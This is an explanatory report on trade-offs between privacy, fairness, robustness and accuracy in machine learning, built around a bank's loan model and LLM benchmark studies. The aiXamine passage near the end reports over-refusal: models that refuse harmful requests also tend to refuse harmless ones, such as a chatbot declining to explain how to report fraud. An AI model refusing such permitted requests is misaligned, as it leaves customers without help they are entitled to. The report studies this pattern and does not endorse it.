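Improvements to security, fairness or transparency can also damage privacy. Adversarial training makes membership inference attacks easier by widening the difference between a model's behaviour on training records and on new ones. The model must also give the right answer for every permitted alteration of a training record, so it fits the whole neighbourhood around each record. Suppose an ordinary model gives the correct answer an average confidence of 97% on training records and 94% on new ones, while an adversarially trained model averages 95% and 80%. An attacker who guesses that confident answers come from training records can exploit a gap of 15 percentage points in the second model, compared with 3 in the first. Cresswell describes tests by Song and colleagues of six common defences against altered inputs, all of which made membership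 inference more successful than it was against the same model with no defence.

Fairness constraints can have a similar effect. They put more weight on the model's errors on group B, and if the data includes only 100 people from that group, the model may reduce those errors by memorising their data. Cresswell reports that this makes it easier to extract information about them.

Some explanations reveal training data without any attack. Ferry and colleagues' survey includes explanations that consist of examples, such as the training records that most influenced a decision. If the bank explains a refusal by showing the applicant the most similar past case, it discloses a customer's record. Other explanations list how strongly each fact about the applicant affects the model's output. These effects may also differ between training records and new ones. If so, each explanation gives the attacker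 another measurement to compare. The bank can reduce the risk by limiting who may request explanations and how often, but this makes its decisions somewhat less transparent.

Private training can limit the leakage from adversarial training. If the bank generates altered versions of each application inside the private procedure, then clips the gradients and adds noise as usual, the ε guarantee still holds. Fairness corrections are harder to combine with private training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that it can't directly use methods that repeat or give extra weight to examples from a small group. If the bank counts every group B application nine times to balance the batch, one person in group B can shift the total by 9C instead of C. To give that person the same guarantee, the bank would need nine times as much noise.

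Privacy protection may also weaken security. Xu and Chen's analysis suggests that a privately trained model learns patterns from the noise added to protect privacy. These patterns are unrelated to the right answer, so an attacker can exploit them with small changes to the input.

A bank may also protect privacy by not collecting a sensitive fact, which can make unfairness harder to find. In 2019, users complained that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits than men with similar finances. According to Ferry and colleagues, the algorithm didn't use gender as an input, a choice meant to protect privacy and promote fairness. Other facts could still stand in for gender, and the lack of gender data made this harder to check.

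### Four sets of faces, one principle at a time

Most of these experiments measure one or two properties. Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024), in *Quantifying the Trade-Offs Between Dimensions of Trustworthy AI*, measured fairness, explainability, privacy and robustness, along with accuracy. They trained models to classify faces by gender on four datasets, tried methods for improving each of the four properties in turn, and recorded how each method affected the other properties.

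| Method | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Privacy | Explainability, fairness and accuracy; robustness varied |
| Training for fairness | Fairness, but only in the most biased models | Fairness, explainability and robustness in the other cases |
| Local gradient alignment, which makes the model respond consistently to nearly identical pictures | Explainability and robustness | Fairness, privacy and accuracy |
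| Data augmentation, which adds more varied pictures to the training data | Robustness, explainability and accuracy | Privacy and fairness, slightly |

Stanford HAI reports that differential privacy reduced accuracy by up to 33 percentage points in some configurations. This worst case does not predict the loss for a typical model. Data augmentation had the fewest harmful side effects, and no method improved all four properties.

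The last result is less bleak than it sounds, because it would probably have occurred even if the methods had no tendency to do damage. If each method improved its own target and had an independent, even chance of improving or worsening each of the other three properties, the chance that a given method improved all three would be 1/8. The chance that none of the four methods did so would be (7/8)⁴, or about 59%.

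Gradient alignment and data augmentation improved both explainability and robustness, while training for fairness mostly made both worse. This makes sense if both depend on how smoothly a model responds to small changes in its input. When the response is smooth, a small change rarely alters the decision, and an explanation of one case also holds for nearly identical ones.

Training for fairness helped only where there was a lot of bias to correct, and elsewhere it could make fairness worse. If the bank's fairness gap is already small, the training may widen it, so the fairness team has to check its own metric as well as the other teams' metrics.

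Kemmerzell and Schreiner tested one method at a time, so their results don't show how the methods would work together. Data augmentation raised accuracy and explainability, while differential privacy lowered both. Combining them might recover some of the loss, but the experiment on digits showed that separate effects don't necessarily add up.

### Noise and encryption in shared training

Federated learning lets several hospitals train one model without pooling their patients' records. Each hospital trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a central server, which combines them. These changes can still reveal something about patients, so the hospitals may also add noise or use encryption.

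*Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Wasif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared these protections on four datasets, including brain scans for detecting Alzheimer's disease and records of credit card fraud. The Alzheimer's experiment divided 4,320 scans among 50 simulated hospitals, about 86 each. In one version, some were specialist hospitals with 80% Alzheimer's cases and the others were general hospitals with 80% healthy patients. Fairness here means the model works about equally well for each hospital, whichever demographic groups its patients belong to.

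The noise added to protect privacy did more harm to small hospitals. One patient makes up a fortieth of the average at a hospital with 40 scans but a 400th at a hospital with 400, so the smaller hospital needs ten times as much noise in its average to hide that patient equally well. Stanford HAI reports that stronger privacy protection reduced accuracy in the Alzheimer's experiment by 14.8 percentage points, and that missed diagnoses rose by 21.4% at hospitals with less data.

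Encryption kept performance more even across hospitals but took two to three times as much computing power. Wasif and colleagues tested one method that lets the server add up the hospitals' changes without decrypting them, and another that splits each change into pieces so that no single party sees the whole. Both methods do little harm to accuracy or fairness because neither has to distort the total.

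However, encryption and noise protect against different things. Encryption stops the server and the other hospitals from reading one hospital's contribution, but it doesn't limit what someone can learn about the training data from the finished model. The noise added for differential privacy does. A bank that mainly distrusts its partners could use encryption and avoid most of the loss of fairness, but encryption isn't enough if the bank is worried about customers attacking the finished model.

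Wasif and colleagues also studied the reverse, how fairness affects privacy. They increased in stages the weight given to hospitals for which the model worked badly. With noise set at ε = 8, membership inference tended to become more successful as the weight increased, though the results fluctuated when hospitals had different mixes of patients. With encryption, leakage rose only slightly.

Wasif and colleagues chose the training settings on a model without privacy or fairness measures and reused them for every other version. Demelius and colleagues found that reusing settings this way makes both accuracy and fairness erratic, so some of the damage from noise may be avoidable.

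The fraud results may also look better than they are. In one comparison of nine privacy methods, each method's accuracy was the same to three decimal places whether the institutions held similar or different data. But only 0.17% of the original transactions were fraudulent, so a model that labelled every transaction legitimate would be right 99.8% of the time. Accuracy would barely fall even if a model missed many more frauds, so the bank would learn more by counting the frauds each model misses.

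### When improvements help each other

Ferry and colleagues found both helpful and harmful links between each pair of fairness, interpretability and privacy. But some apparent benefits are worthless. If the bank refused everyone, its decisions would be equal across groups, easy to explain and completely private, because it wouldn't need any training data. A strict privacy setting can have a milder form of this effect. Demelius and colleagues describe earlier work by Farrand and colleagues in which strict privacy guarantees sometimes improved fairness because the model became more random. The bank should check how accurate the model still is before counting such a result as a benefit.

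Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues (2025) report the most optimistic recent result in *FAIRPLAI*, which presents a method that trains models at several levels of privacy and fairness and lets people choose among them. They tested it on five datasets, with the privacy parameter ε ranging from 0.1 to 10, and concluded that differential privacy improved fairness between racial groups but had mixed effects on fairness between the sexes.

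The paper's figures give this conclusion limited support. On COMPAS, the court data, the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions was 24 percentage points under strong privacy and 7 points at ε = 10, so stronger privacy came with a wider gap. On student records, the gap was 10 points under strong privacy and 2 points at ε = 10. On the income data, it stayed between 16 and 22 points. These figures cover whole datasets, so they could hide an improvement for race. But one comparison also gives the fair and private models an accuracy of 51% on the income data, little better than chance, while another table gives the selected model 82%. Privacy may well have improved fairness in some cases, but the paper doesn't establish this firmly.

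Sanchez and colleagues also set limits in advance for the gap between groups and for accuracy, and report that the selected models met both at ε = 1 on three of the five datasets. If that result holds up, it is more useful to the bank than the claim about race, because the bank needs a model that passes all its thresholds, whether or not privacy improves fairness.

Private training more reliably improves fairness in who gets exposed. In an earlier example, a membership inference attack identified 1% of group A's customers and 11% of group B's. The ε guarantee applies to every individual, and so to every group. With ε = 1 and a false alarm rate of 1% in each group, an attack can identify at most 2.7% of the customers in either group, the same limit as before. Private training can therefore widen the gap in accuracy between groups while keeping the gap in leakage small.

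Groups can still face different privacy risks below that ceiling. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) tests a version of private training designed to reduce these differences. This version made privacy risks more equal between groups, in over 90% of cases without increasing the risk for the groups that had been better protected. It reduced accuracy slightly more than ordinary private training does and used a small part of the privacy budget. It didn't make outcomes less fair, but any unfair outcomes caused by private training remained.

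Some improvements help several principles because they remove a shared cause of failure. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cite work by Yeom and colleagues showing that models which do badly on new data tend to leak more about their training data. They also found that accuracy on the rare 8s depended on how many the model had to learn from, whether or not it was trained with privacy protection. More data from group B should therefore make the model more accurate for that group and less dependent on any one member's data. The bank would have to collect more personal information to do this, which would improve privacy by reducing leakage per person but weaken it by increasing the amount of data the bank holds.

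Privacy noise can occasionally help. Xu and Chen mention a recent theoretical result in which it makes a two-layer network perform better on new data when each example has a very large number of features. In their own analysis, they find the harmful effects when examples have a moderate number of features. These results can both be true, and a bank with a few dozen facts about each applicant is probably closer to the case Xu and Chen analyzed.

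### Data, method and privacy level

Whether improving one principle damages another depends first on the data. Small groups are at risk, and so are larger groups whose cases are hard to learn. Demelius and colleagues report earlier evidence that even a majority group can suffer more if its gradients are larger. The effect also depends on the starting point, since training for fairness helped only the most biased face classifiers.

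Whether improving one principle damages another can depend more on the method than on the principle. Noise and encryption both protect privacy but affect small hospitals very differently. Data augmentation and gradient alignment both improve robustness, but one raised accuracy and the other lowered it.

The accuracy gap between groups can widen and then narrow as privacy gets stronger. In an invented example, a model is right for 90% of group A and 86% of group B without privacy, for 87% and 75% at ε = 5, and for 52% and 51% at ε = 0.1. The gap goes from 4 points to 12 and then to 1, but the last model is too inaccurate to be useful. Real results are less tidy. On data from an AIDS drug trial, Sanchez and colleagues found that the gap rose and fell with no clear trend. The bank therefore can't infer the effect at one value of ε from a test at another.

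The experiments apply fairly directly to a bank's loan model. Demelius and colleagues used small networks, with 256 units in the hidden layer, for data in tables. A bank could use a similar network and repeat the experiment on its own data. None of the experiments bears on accountability, since retraining a model doesn't change who is responsible for it.

It is less clear how far the results apply to large models. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov saw the same pattern in an image model with 27 million parameters, so it isn't confined to tiny networks. But private training of that model took about four days instead of eight hours, and they could complete only one full run. Today's largest models are thousands of times bigger, and researchers can't train dozens of versions to separate one effect from another.

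Developers of large models can also train on public data first, without noise, and use private training only to adapt the model to sensitive records. This option was mostly unavailable for these small classifiers. Xu and Chen cite work in which it raised accuracy by 30% compared with private training from scratch. Their own analysis shows that the benefit shrinks as the private data becomes less like the public data. If group B's applications look unlike anything in the public data, group B will probably benefit least.

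## Whether the conflicts are unavoidable

The bank could eventually go back to testing each principle separately if better training methods could remove the conflicts between them. But no method can remove a conflict that follows from the definitions. The best-known conflicts of this kind are between different measures of fairness, so they involve only one principle.

### Conflicts within fairness

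In 2016, reporters at the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. They found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of Black and white defendants labelled high-risk went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that when reoffending rates differ between groups, a tool that passes Northpointe's test must have unequal error rates.

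The proof uses four numbers for each group. The base rate, p, is the share of the group that reoffends. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it labels low risk. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of high-risk labels that are correct.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly labels (1 − FNR) × pN of them high risk. The ratio of wrong to correct high-risk labels is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so multiplying by that ratio gives the number of wrong ones. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend then gives

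FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the PPV is 0.8 and the FNR is 0.2 in both groups, but the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffend, labelled high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Do not reoffend, labelled high risk | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

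The label is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet someone who would not reoffend is four times as likely to get the label in the first group. If p is the share of a group that reoffends, p/(1 − p) is 1 for the first group and 0.25 for the second, so the false positive rates must differ by that factor when the other terms are equal. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal positive predictive values and false negative rates, the false positive rate would therefore be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

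Chouldechova also calculates how such a gap affects punishments. If a high-risk label adds 12 months to a sentence, a gap of 15 percentage points adds an average of 1.8 months for people in the first group who would not have reoffended.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a label. They wanted the scores to be calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. They also wanted reoffenders to have the same average score, y, in both groups, and non-reoffenders to have the same average score, x. Calibration makes a group's scores add up to the number of people who reoffend, so

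(1 − p)x + py = p, which gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

If y is 0.7, x must be 0.3 in the group with a base rate of 0.5 and 0.075 in the group with a base rate of 0.2. The two values of x can be equal only if the base rates are equal or y is 1, which means perfect prediction. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it also applies to a judge's estimates.

Both proofs take the recorded outcomes as given. COMPAS relies on arrests to measure reoffending, so better records might narrow the gap in base rates and thereby reduce the conflict, but a better model trained on the same records could not.

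The bank's own standard of fairness avoids the problem because it requires only equal rates of wrongful refusal. Suppose a regulator also wanted approvals to be equally reliable in both groups. If 80% of group A and 60% of group B are able to repay, the odds of repayment, p/(1 − p), are 4 in group A and 1.5 in group B. People who would default would then get loans about 2.7 times as often in group A as in group B, and the bank would fail any test that also required those rates to be equal. Because fairness itself can be tested in several ways that conflict, a team that reports several fairness metrics has to interpret them together, and somebody has to decide which ones matter most.

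### Approximate fairness

Few regulators would insist on exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues asked what happens if the groups are allowed to differ by a few percentage points on each measure.

They derived a formula for how much room a tolerance leaves when the measures are overall accuracy and the two error rates. In effect, the false positive and false negative rates within a group may differ by at most 2t/g, where t is the tolerance and g is the gap in base rates. With a tolerance of 5 points and a base-rate gap of 20 points, the two rates may differ by up to 50 points, which allows 75% of all possible pairs of error rates. But those pairs include the error rates of a coin toss, which is wrong half the time about everyone, so the 75% is not the chance of finding a useful model.

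Replacing accuracy with PPV makes the conflict harder to avoid. In the table above, the false positive rates are 15 points apart. A more accurate tool could bring every gap within 5 points. For example, PPVs of 90% and 85% and FNRs of 25% and 20% would give false positive rates of 8.3% and 3.5%. The tool would pass a test with a 5-point tolerance, but a non-reoffender in the first group would still be more than twice as likely to get a high-risk label. When rates are low, a tolerance in percentage points can permit a large relative difference.

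Bell and colleagues then looked for approximately fair selections in real data. They used five datasets for 16 prediction tasks, although *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) reports 18 datasets. For each task, a program searched for a list of people to select that kept the FPR, FNR and PPV nearly equal across groups without reducing the PPV. It found one, for at least some list lengths, in 29 of the 32 combinations of task and group characteristic.

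One of the three failures involved a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. The program did better on a task about travel times, even though the racial groups' base rates were slightly further apart, ranging from 49% to 69%. Chouldechova's equation explains this through the ratio p/(1 − p), which differs between the highest and lowest groups by a factor of nearly 4 in the exam data but only 2.4 in the travel data. The same gap in base rates therefore causes more trouble for rare outcomes, such as fraud, than for common ones.

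The program knew the true outcomes when it chose the lists, whereas a bank doesn't know who will repay. So Bell and colleagues show that approximately fair selections usually exist, but leave open whether a trained model would find them. They also show that dividing people into smaller groups, for instance by race and sex together, usually widens the largest gap in base rates and so makes fair selections rarer.

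Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction, but their theorem doesn't specify how much tolerance a bank would need. Bell and colleagues report that a tolerance of 5 points is often enough when base rates differ by 10 points, and sometimes when they differ by 20, but are unsure how well these figures generalise.

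### Fairness and accuracy

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a limit on accuracy when a model has to select the same share of every group. Suppose the bank approves a share q of both groups. In group A, where 80% would repay, at least |0.8 − q| of its decisions must be wrong, because each mistake changes the number of approvals by only one. In group B, at least |0.6 − q| must be wrong. Whatever q is, these add up to at least 0.2, so

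error in group A + error in group B ≥ |base rate A − base rate B| = 0.20

and the bank must be wrong about at least 10% of one group.

This limit may not affect the bank yet. Its model has an error rate of 12% in each group, and the two rates add up to 24%, which is above the 20% minimum. A better model with an error rate of only 5% in each group could not approve equal shares, however its developers trained it. The conflict therefore becomes harder to avoid as models improve.

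The error rates in Zhao and Gordon's own experiment also stayed above the limit. They predicted which Americans earned at least $50,000 a year, using census data in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women did. The limit was 19.7%, and an ordinary network's error rates for men and women added up to 27.5%. They then trained the network to hide people's sex from a second network trained to predict it. This cut the gap between men's and women's selection rates from 18.9 points to 3.2, while overall error rose from 15.7% to 16.6%. When they penalized the network much more heavily for revealing sex, the gap fell only to 2.8 points and overall error rose to 20.1%. The bank could learn from these results, but not from the theorem alone, that removing most of the gap adds little error and that removing more may not be worth the added error.

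The loss of accuracy also depends on the fairness metric. A perfectly accurate model would approve groups at different rates whenever their shares of creditworthy applicants differed, but its rates of wrongful refusal would be equal, because it would refuse no creditworthy applicants. The bank's chosen standard, equal rates of wrongful refusal, is therefore easier to reconcile with accuracy than equal approval rates.

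Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested a similar fairness standard, equal recall, on four problems. Equal recall means that a programme reaches the same share of the people in need in each group. For a lender, that corresponds to approving the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group. In one problem, a county in Kansas could offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of going to jail. The others involved choosing homes for safety inspections, identifying students at risk of dropping out, and identifying school fundraising projects that needed help.

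Without a correction, recall was at least 50% higher for the favoured group in the models Rodolfa and colleagues chose, and in one setting the disparity reached 250%. They then gave each group its own cut-off score, chosen on earlier data, and tested the cut-offs on later data. Fairness improved substantially, while precision, the share of selected people who were in need, changed by less than one percentage point in every setting. This is probably because moving the cut-offs changes the selection only among people near the margin, whose estimated risks are similar.

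This is good evidence that a correction can be made with almost no loss, but it assumes a fixed number of places, a single fairness metric and permission to use different cut-offs for different groups. A bank may lack that permission or the necessary data. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) points out that American credit law controls what information lenders may collect about people.

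There are also exceptions in theory. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that for some patterns of data, no model with exactly equal rates of wrongful refusal is more accurate than one that gives everybody the same answer. The result applies only to those patterns, so it doesn't show that the bank's data has this problem.

### Privacy and fairness together

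Cummings and colleagues proved in 2019 that a classifier can't simultaneously satisfy differential privacy with δ = 0, have exactly equal rates of wrongful refusal across groups, and be more accurate than a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same answer. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) describes this result. Agarwal extended it in 2020 to every distribution of data and to approximately equal rates. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* reports a version that also covers equal selection rates.

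The conflict comes from the definition of privacy. When δ is zero, changing one person's record can make a result of training much less likely but never impossible. Changing records one at a time can turn any dataset into any other of the same size, so any model the bank might get from its real data is one it might also get from a very different dataset. If a model approves some people and refuses others, there is a dataset on which it approves every creditworthy person in group A and refuses every creditworthy person in group B, which is as unfair as a model can be. A procedure that guarantees fairness on whatever data it receives must therefore never produce such a model. It can only produce models that give everyone the same answer.

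This impossibility is exact, but it holds only under strict conditions. It requires δ to be zero, while standard private training allows a small δ. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* describes two algorithms by Jagielski and colleagues that use a small δ to combine privacy with a fairness requirement on both kinds of error. The proof also requires fairness to hold with certainty on every dataset. According to *Fair Inputs and Fair Outputs* (2020), Cummings and colleagues also gave a private algorithm that is approximately fair with high probability.

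*Improving Fairness and Privacy in Selection Problems* (2020) shows that one method of protecting privacy can also be perfectly fair under certain conditions. The method chooses at random but is more likely to pick better options. It becomes less accurate as the privacy guarantee gets stronger.

Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, surveys these results and concludes that a unified theory of privacy, fairness and accuracy "remains incomplete". Watson proposes a minimum sample size for achieving all three, proportional to

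d / (ε² × s × F²)

where d is the number of facts about each person, s is the smaller group's share of the data and F is the largest permitted fairness gap. Halving ε or F would require four times as much data.

The formula is a useful reminder that more data can ease the conflict, but the bank shouldn't base its plans on it. Watson derives it from two conditions, which require samples of about d/ε and 1/(ε²sF²), ignoring constants. The larger sample is enough to meet both. With 30 facts per applicant, ε = 1, a group making up 10% of the data and a permitted gap of 5 percentage points, the larger sample is about 4,000 people, while the combined formula gives 120,000.

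Watson also reproduces results by Pannekoek and Spigler on census income data, with ε at 0.1 for the private models.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.1% | 13.1 points |
| Private network | 84.0% | 13.6 points |
| Fair network | 79.3% | 5.7 points |
| Private and fair network | 83.0% | 4.8 points |
| Private and fair logistic regression | 74.9% | 0.3 points |

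In these figures, the private and fair network lost only about one point of accuracy and the fair network lost nearly five, although Watson's text describes the private and fair network as losing the most. The logistic regression, a simpler model, came close to exact equality and was about as accurate as predicting a low income for everybody, which resembles the constant classifier in the theorem. The network's result suggests that a developer who accepts a gap of a few points can avoid most of the accuracy loss, at least on this dataset.

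Privacy researchers have responded to an impossibility result by adopting a weaker standard. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they couldn't learn without it. But if a survey finds that 99 of 100 people in your district smoke, a stranger can guess that you smoke even if you never took part. Cynthia Dwork proved that, in general, no useful release of data could meet Dalenius's standard. Differential privacy, the weaker standard, limits only how much your own record adds to what others can learn.

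### Simpler models and causal models

No theorem in this area shows that an accurate model has to be hard to understand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long argued that it doesn't, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns. Part of her argument is that many different models are often almost equally accurate, so there is a good chance that one of them is simple. Dai and Xiao describe recent algorithms that can list such near-best models in minutes. The argument still assumes that a simple model is among them, which is more plausible for a bank with 30 facts about each applicant than for a system that reads photographs. The bank can check by training the best simple model it can and comparing its accuracy with that of a more complex model.

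Binkyte and colleagues more ambitiously propose building models around the causes of an outcome. Developers could then use a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, to remove only the influences they consider unfair or unreliable.

They illustrate this by predicting which of 6,000 invented patients will return to hospital within 30 days. In their graph, age affects the outcome directly, through laboratory results, and through type of insurance. They accept only the path through laboratory results as fair. Each hospital also leaves its own marks on medical images, and these help predict the outcome in the training data without causing it.

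A standard fairness correction penalised every link between age and the prediction. It couldn't distinguish the path through insurance from the one through laboratory results, so it weakened both and made the predictions less accurate. The causal model used only the laboratory results and the identity of the hospital. It scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability, and second best on robustness, behind a method trained on a wider range of hospitals.

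Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge how much of this depends on the set-up. They gave the causal model the true graph, which nobody has for real patients, and tried only one set of equations. They defined explainability as the share of variation in the predictions that came from approved facts, so a model built only from approved facts would always get a perfect score. Their privacy test was whether an attacker could guess a patient's insurance type, and their fairness test was how much the prediction depended on insurance type, so dropping insurance was likely to help with both. Only the causal model received the hospital's identity directly, which probably explains some of its lead in accuracy.

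The proposal doesn't refute Zhao and Gordon, because it defines fairness differently. Under its definition, a causal model can count as fair even if it selects more people from one group, provided it does so for an approved reason. Someone who thinks that poor laboratory results reflect years of unequal care could reject the causal path that Binkyte and colleagues accept, and Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that such disagreements are about values. They also expect that strong privacy will often still reduce accuracy somewhat. They want benchmarks that measure all the objectives together, so even if causal models work as hoped, their supporters are not recommending a return to separate testing.

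### What each kind of conflict means for testing

The bank can calculate whether the requirements are mathematically incompatible before it trains a model. Suppose the regulator allows the two groups to differ by at most 2 percentage points in each of PPV, FNR and FPR. If the bank wrongly refuses about a tenth of creditworthy applicants, Chouldechova's equation implies that, to meet those limits, borrowers would have to repay about 98% of approved loans in group A and 96% in group B. The current figures are 93% and 94%. The bank can show the regulator this result and ask which requirement to relax. Testing the three measures separately would produce one failure after another, because each correction would push a different measure over its limit.

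Other conflicts involve a loss that has to be measured, such as the accuracy that Zhao and Gordon lost by narrowing the gap in selection rates. For these, the bank needs to run joint tests on its own data at several levels of strictness, because the first few points of improvement may cause little loss and the last one a large loss. It also has to repeat the tests when its applicants change, since base rates and sample sizes affect the result.

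Some harm may also be specific to one technique. For example, noise harmed small hospitals more than encryption did. Before the bank accepts such harm, it should test another technique that gives the protection it needs.

It is often hard to tell whether a conflict comes from the technique used or would arise with any technique. Dai and Xiao define a trade-off by the best possible model, not by the models that have been tried. A single experiment that avoids a conflict shows that it is avoidable. Proving that a conflict is unavoidable requires a theorem, since no number of failed attempts can rule out a technique that would succeed, and the theorem applies only to the definitions it uses.

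If a joint test shows that a privacy method doesn't harm fairness, the bank could reasonably test privacy and fairness separately until it changes the method or the applicants change.

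## Whether scores on different principles move together in language models

The bank can retrain a small loan model dozens of times to see how a privacy method affects fairness. It can't do that with a large language model it buys from another company, such as one that answers customers' questions about their loans. But researchers can give many large language models the same tests and check whether those that do well on one principle also do well on another. If so, the bank could skip some of its own testing.

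### Nine scores for 121 models

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested 121 language models in more than 5,000 runs. Its 46 tests form nine groups, and a model's score in each group is the average of its scores on that group's tests, from 0 to 100. One group covers privacy and another covers fairness. Others cover parts of security, such as answering correctly when someone has altered the text and resisting adversarial prompts, which are written to make a model drop its safeguards. The rest include whether a model handles harmful requests safely and whether it still answers harmless ones. No group covers transparency or accountability.

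To see whether two scores move together, researchers calculate the correlation coefficient r. If x and y are a model's two scores, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all models, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The correlation coefficient, r, between scores on two principles is 1 if the scores rise together along a straight line, −1 if one falls along a straight line as the other rises, and near 0 if there is no straight-line pattern. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one score that a straight line could predict from the other.

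| Pair of scores | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on altered text and on unusual styles of text | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.83 |
| Avoiding false statements and writing secure code | 0.73 | 0.62 to 0.81 |
| Privacy and handling harmful requests safely | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
| Answering harmless requests and handling harmful ones safely | −0.22 | −0.40 to −0.02 |
| Answering harmless requests and resisting adversarial prompts | −0.39 | −0.54 to −0.20 |

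Privacy was only weakly related to most of the other scores. Its eight correlations averaged 0.13, ignoring sign, and six of them were too small to distinguish from chance. Without the 0.38 in the table, the other seven average about 0.09, close to the 0.08 expected by chance from a hundred models with unrelated scores. A model's other scores are therefore little help in predicting its privacy score, except that models that handle harmful requests safely tend to do somewhat better on privacy.

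The 5,000 runs make these results sound more precise than they are. Each model contributes one point to each correlation, and the width of the intervals implies about 100 points. With that many, a measured correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they count models from the same family as independent evidence. Five of the 20 top-ranked models belong to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, and all five score above 98 for resisting adversarial prompts and below 55 for privacy.

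Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, and Deniz and colleagues call these negative correlations a "safety tax". A bank's chatbot might, for example, refuse to explain how to report a fraud because the question mentions fraud. Some of the correlation is almost automatic, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful requests while failing every harmless one. But an r of −0.39 accounts for only 15% of the variation, and developers can sometimes improve both scores. Between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's smaller models, the score for resisting adversarial prompts rose from 70.5 to 98.5 while the score for answering harmless requests rose from 67.2 to 82.3.

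### How the choice of metric affects the correlation

Earlier comparisons gave quite different impressions, partly because the researchers defined their metrics differently. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) measured 30 models on accuracy, fairness, robustness and four other properties. Accuracy, fairness and robustness were very strongly correlated, which might suggest that a developer who improves accuracy also improves the other two without separate work.

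However, their fairness metric was the share of questions a model still got right after the researchers rewrote them, for instance in another dialect. Their robustness metric was calculated the same way, but with changes such as typing errors. In one example, the scores on an anatomy test were 57.1% for accuracy, 55.1% for robustness and 52.4% for fairness. A model that gets few of the original questions right can't score well on any of the three metrics, so they were bound to rise and fall together.

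A different fairness test in the same study gave the opposite result. Its questions are about people from different social groups, and some don't contain enough information to answer. The three most accurate models on this test (89.5%, 48.4% and 44.9% correct) were the only ones whose answers to the unanswerable questions leaned towards common prejudices. A developer could therefore report that fairness improved or worsened with accuracy, depending on the test.

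*Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Cecchini, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2024) defines robustness as giving the same answer after a small change to the question, whether or not the answer is right. One model, flan t5 xxl, had one of the highest robustness scores (0.88) and the lowest accuracy score (0.22). Across the 11 models tested, the published averages give a correlation of only about 0.2 between accuracy and robustness.

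LangTest, the testing toolkit used in the study, also measured how often models avoided toxic text. Llama 2 7B had the highest score on this measure, 0.98, but was below average on both accuracy and robustness. Mistral 7B was among the most robust models but had the lowest toxicity-avoidance score, 0.39. Across the nine models scored on both robustness and toxicity, the correlation is almost exactly zero. But nine models are far too few to show that the two are unrelated, because the true correlation could be as strong as 0.6 in either direction. The study has no scores for fairness or privacy.

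*TRUSTLLM*, a 2024 study of 16 models on more than 30 datasets, set out principles for eight aspects of trustworthiness but tested only six, leaving out transparency and accountability. Two years later, *aiXamine* also left these two untested, so these comparisons can't show whether models from more open or more accountable companies are also fairer or better at protecting privacy.

### What a weak correlation can't show

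Privacy scores correlate only weakly with scores on other principles, so they can't be reliably inferred from them. If a supplier tells the bank that its model is excellent at refusing harmful requests and rarely makes things up, the bank still knows little about whether the model will reveal personal data, and has to test privacy separately.

A correlation across models doesn't show whether a supplier can change one model's privacy without affecting its fairness, because different companies built those models in different ways. Answering that question requires comparing the same model before and after the change. In the invented example below, four companies apply the same privacy intervention to their models.

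| Model | Privacy before | Fairness before | Privacy after | Fairness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| D | 70 | 80 | 80 | 70 |

The correlation between privacy and fairness scores is zero both before and after the intervention, even though the intervention lowered every model's fairness score by 10 points. Across all eight versions together, the correlation would be only −0.2, because the differences between companies are larger than the effect of the intervention.

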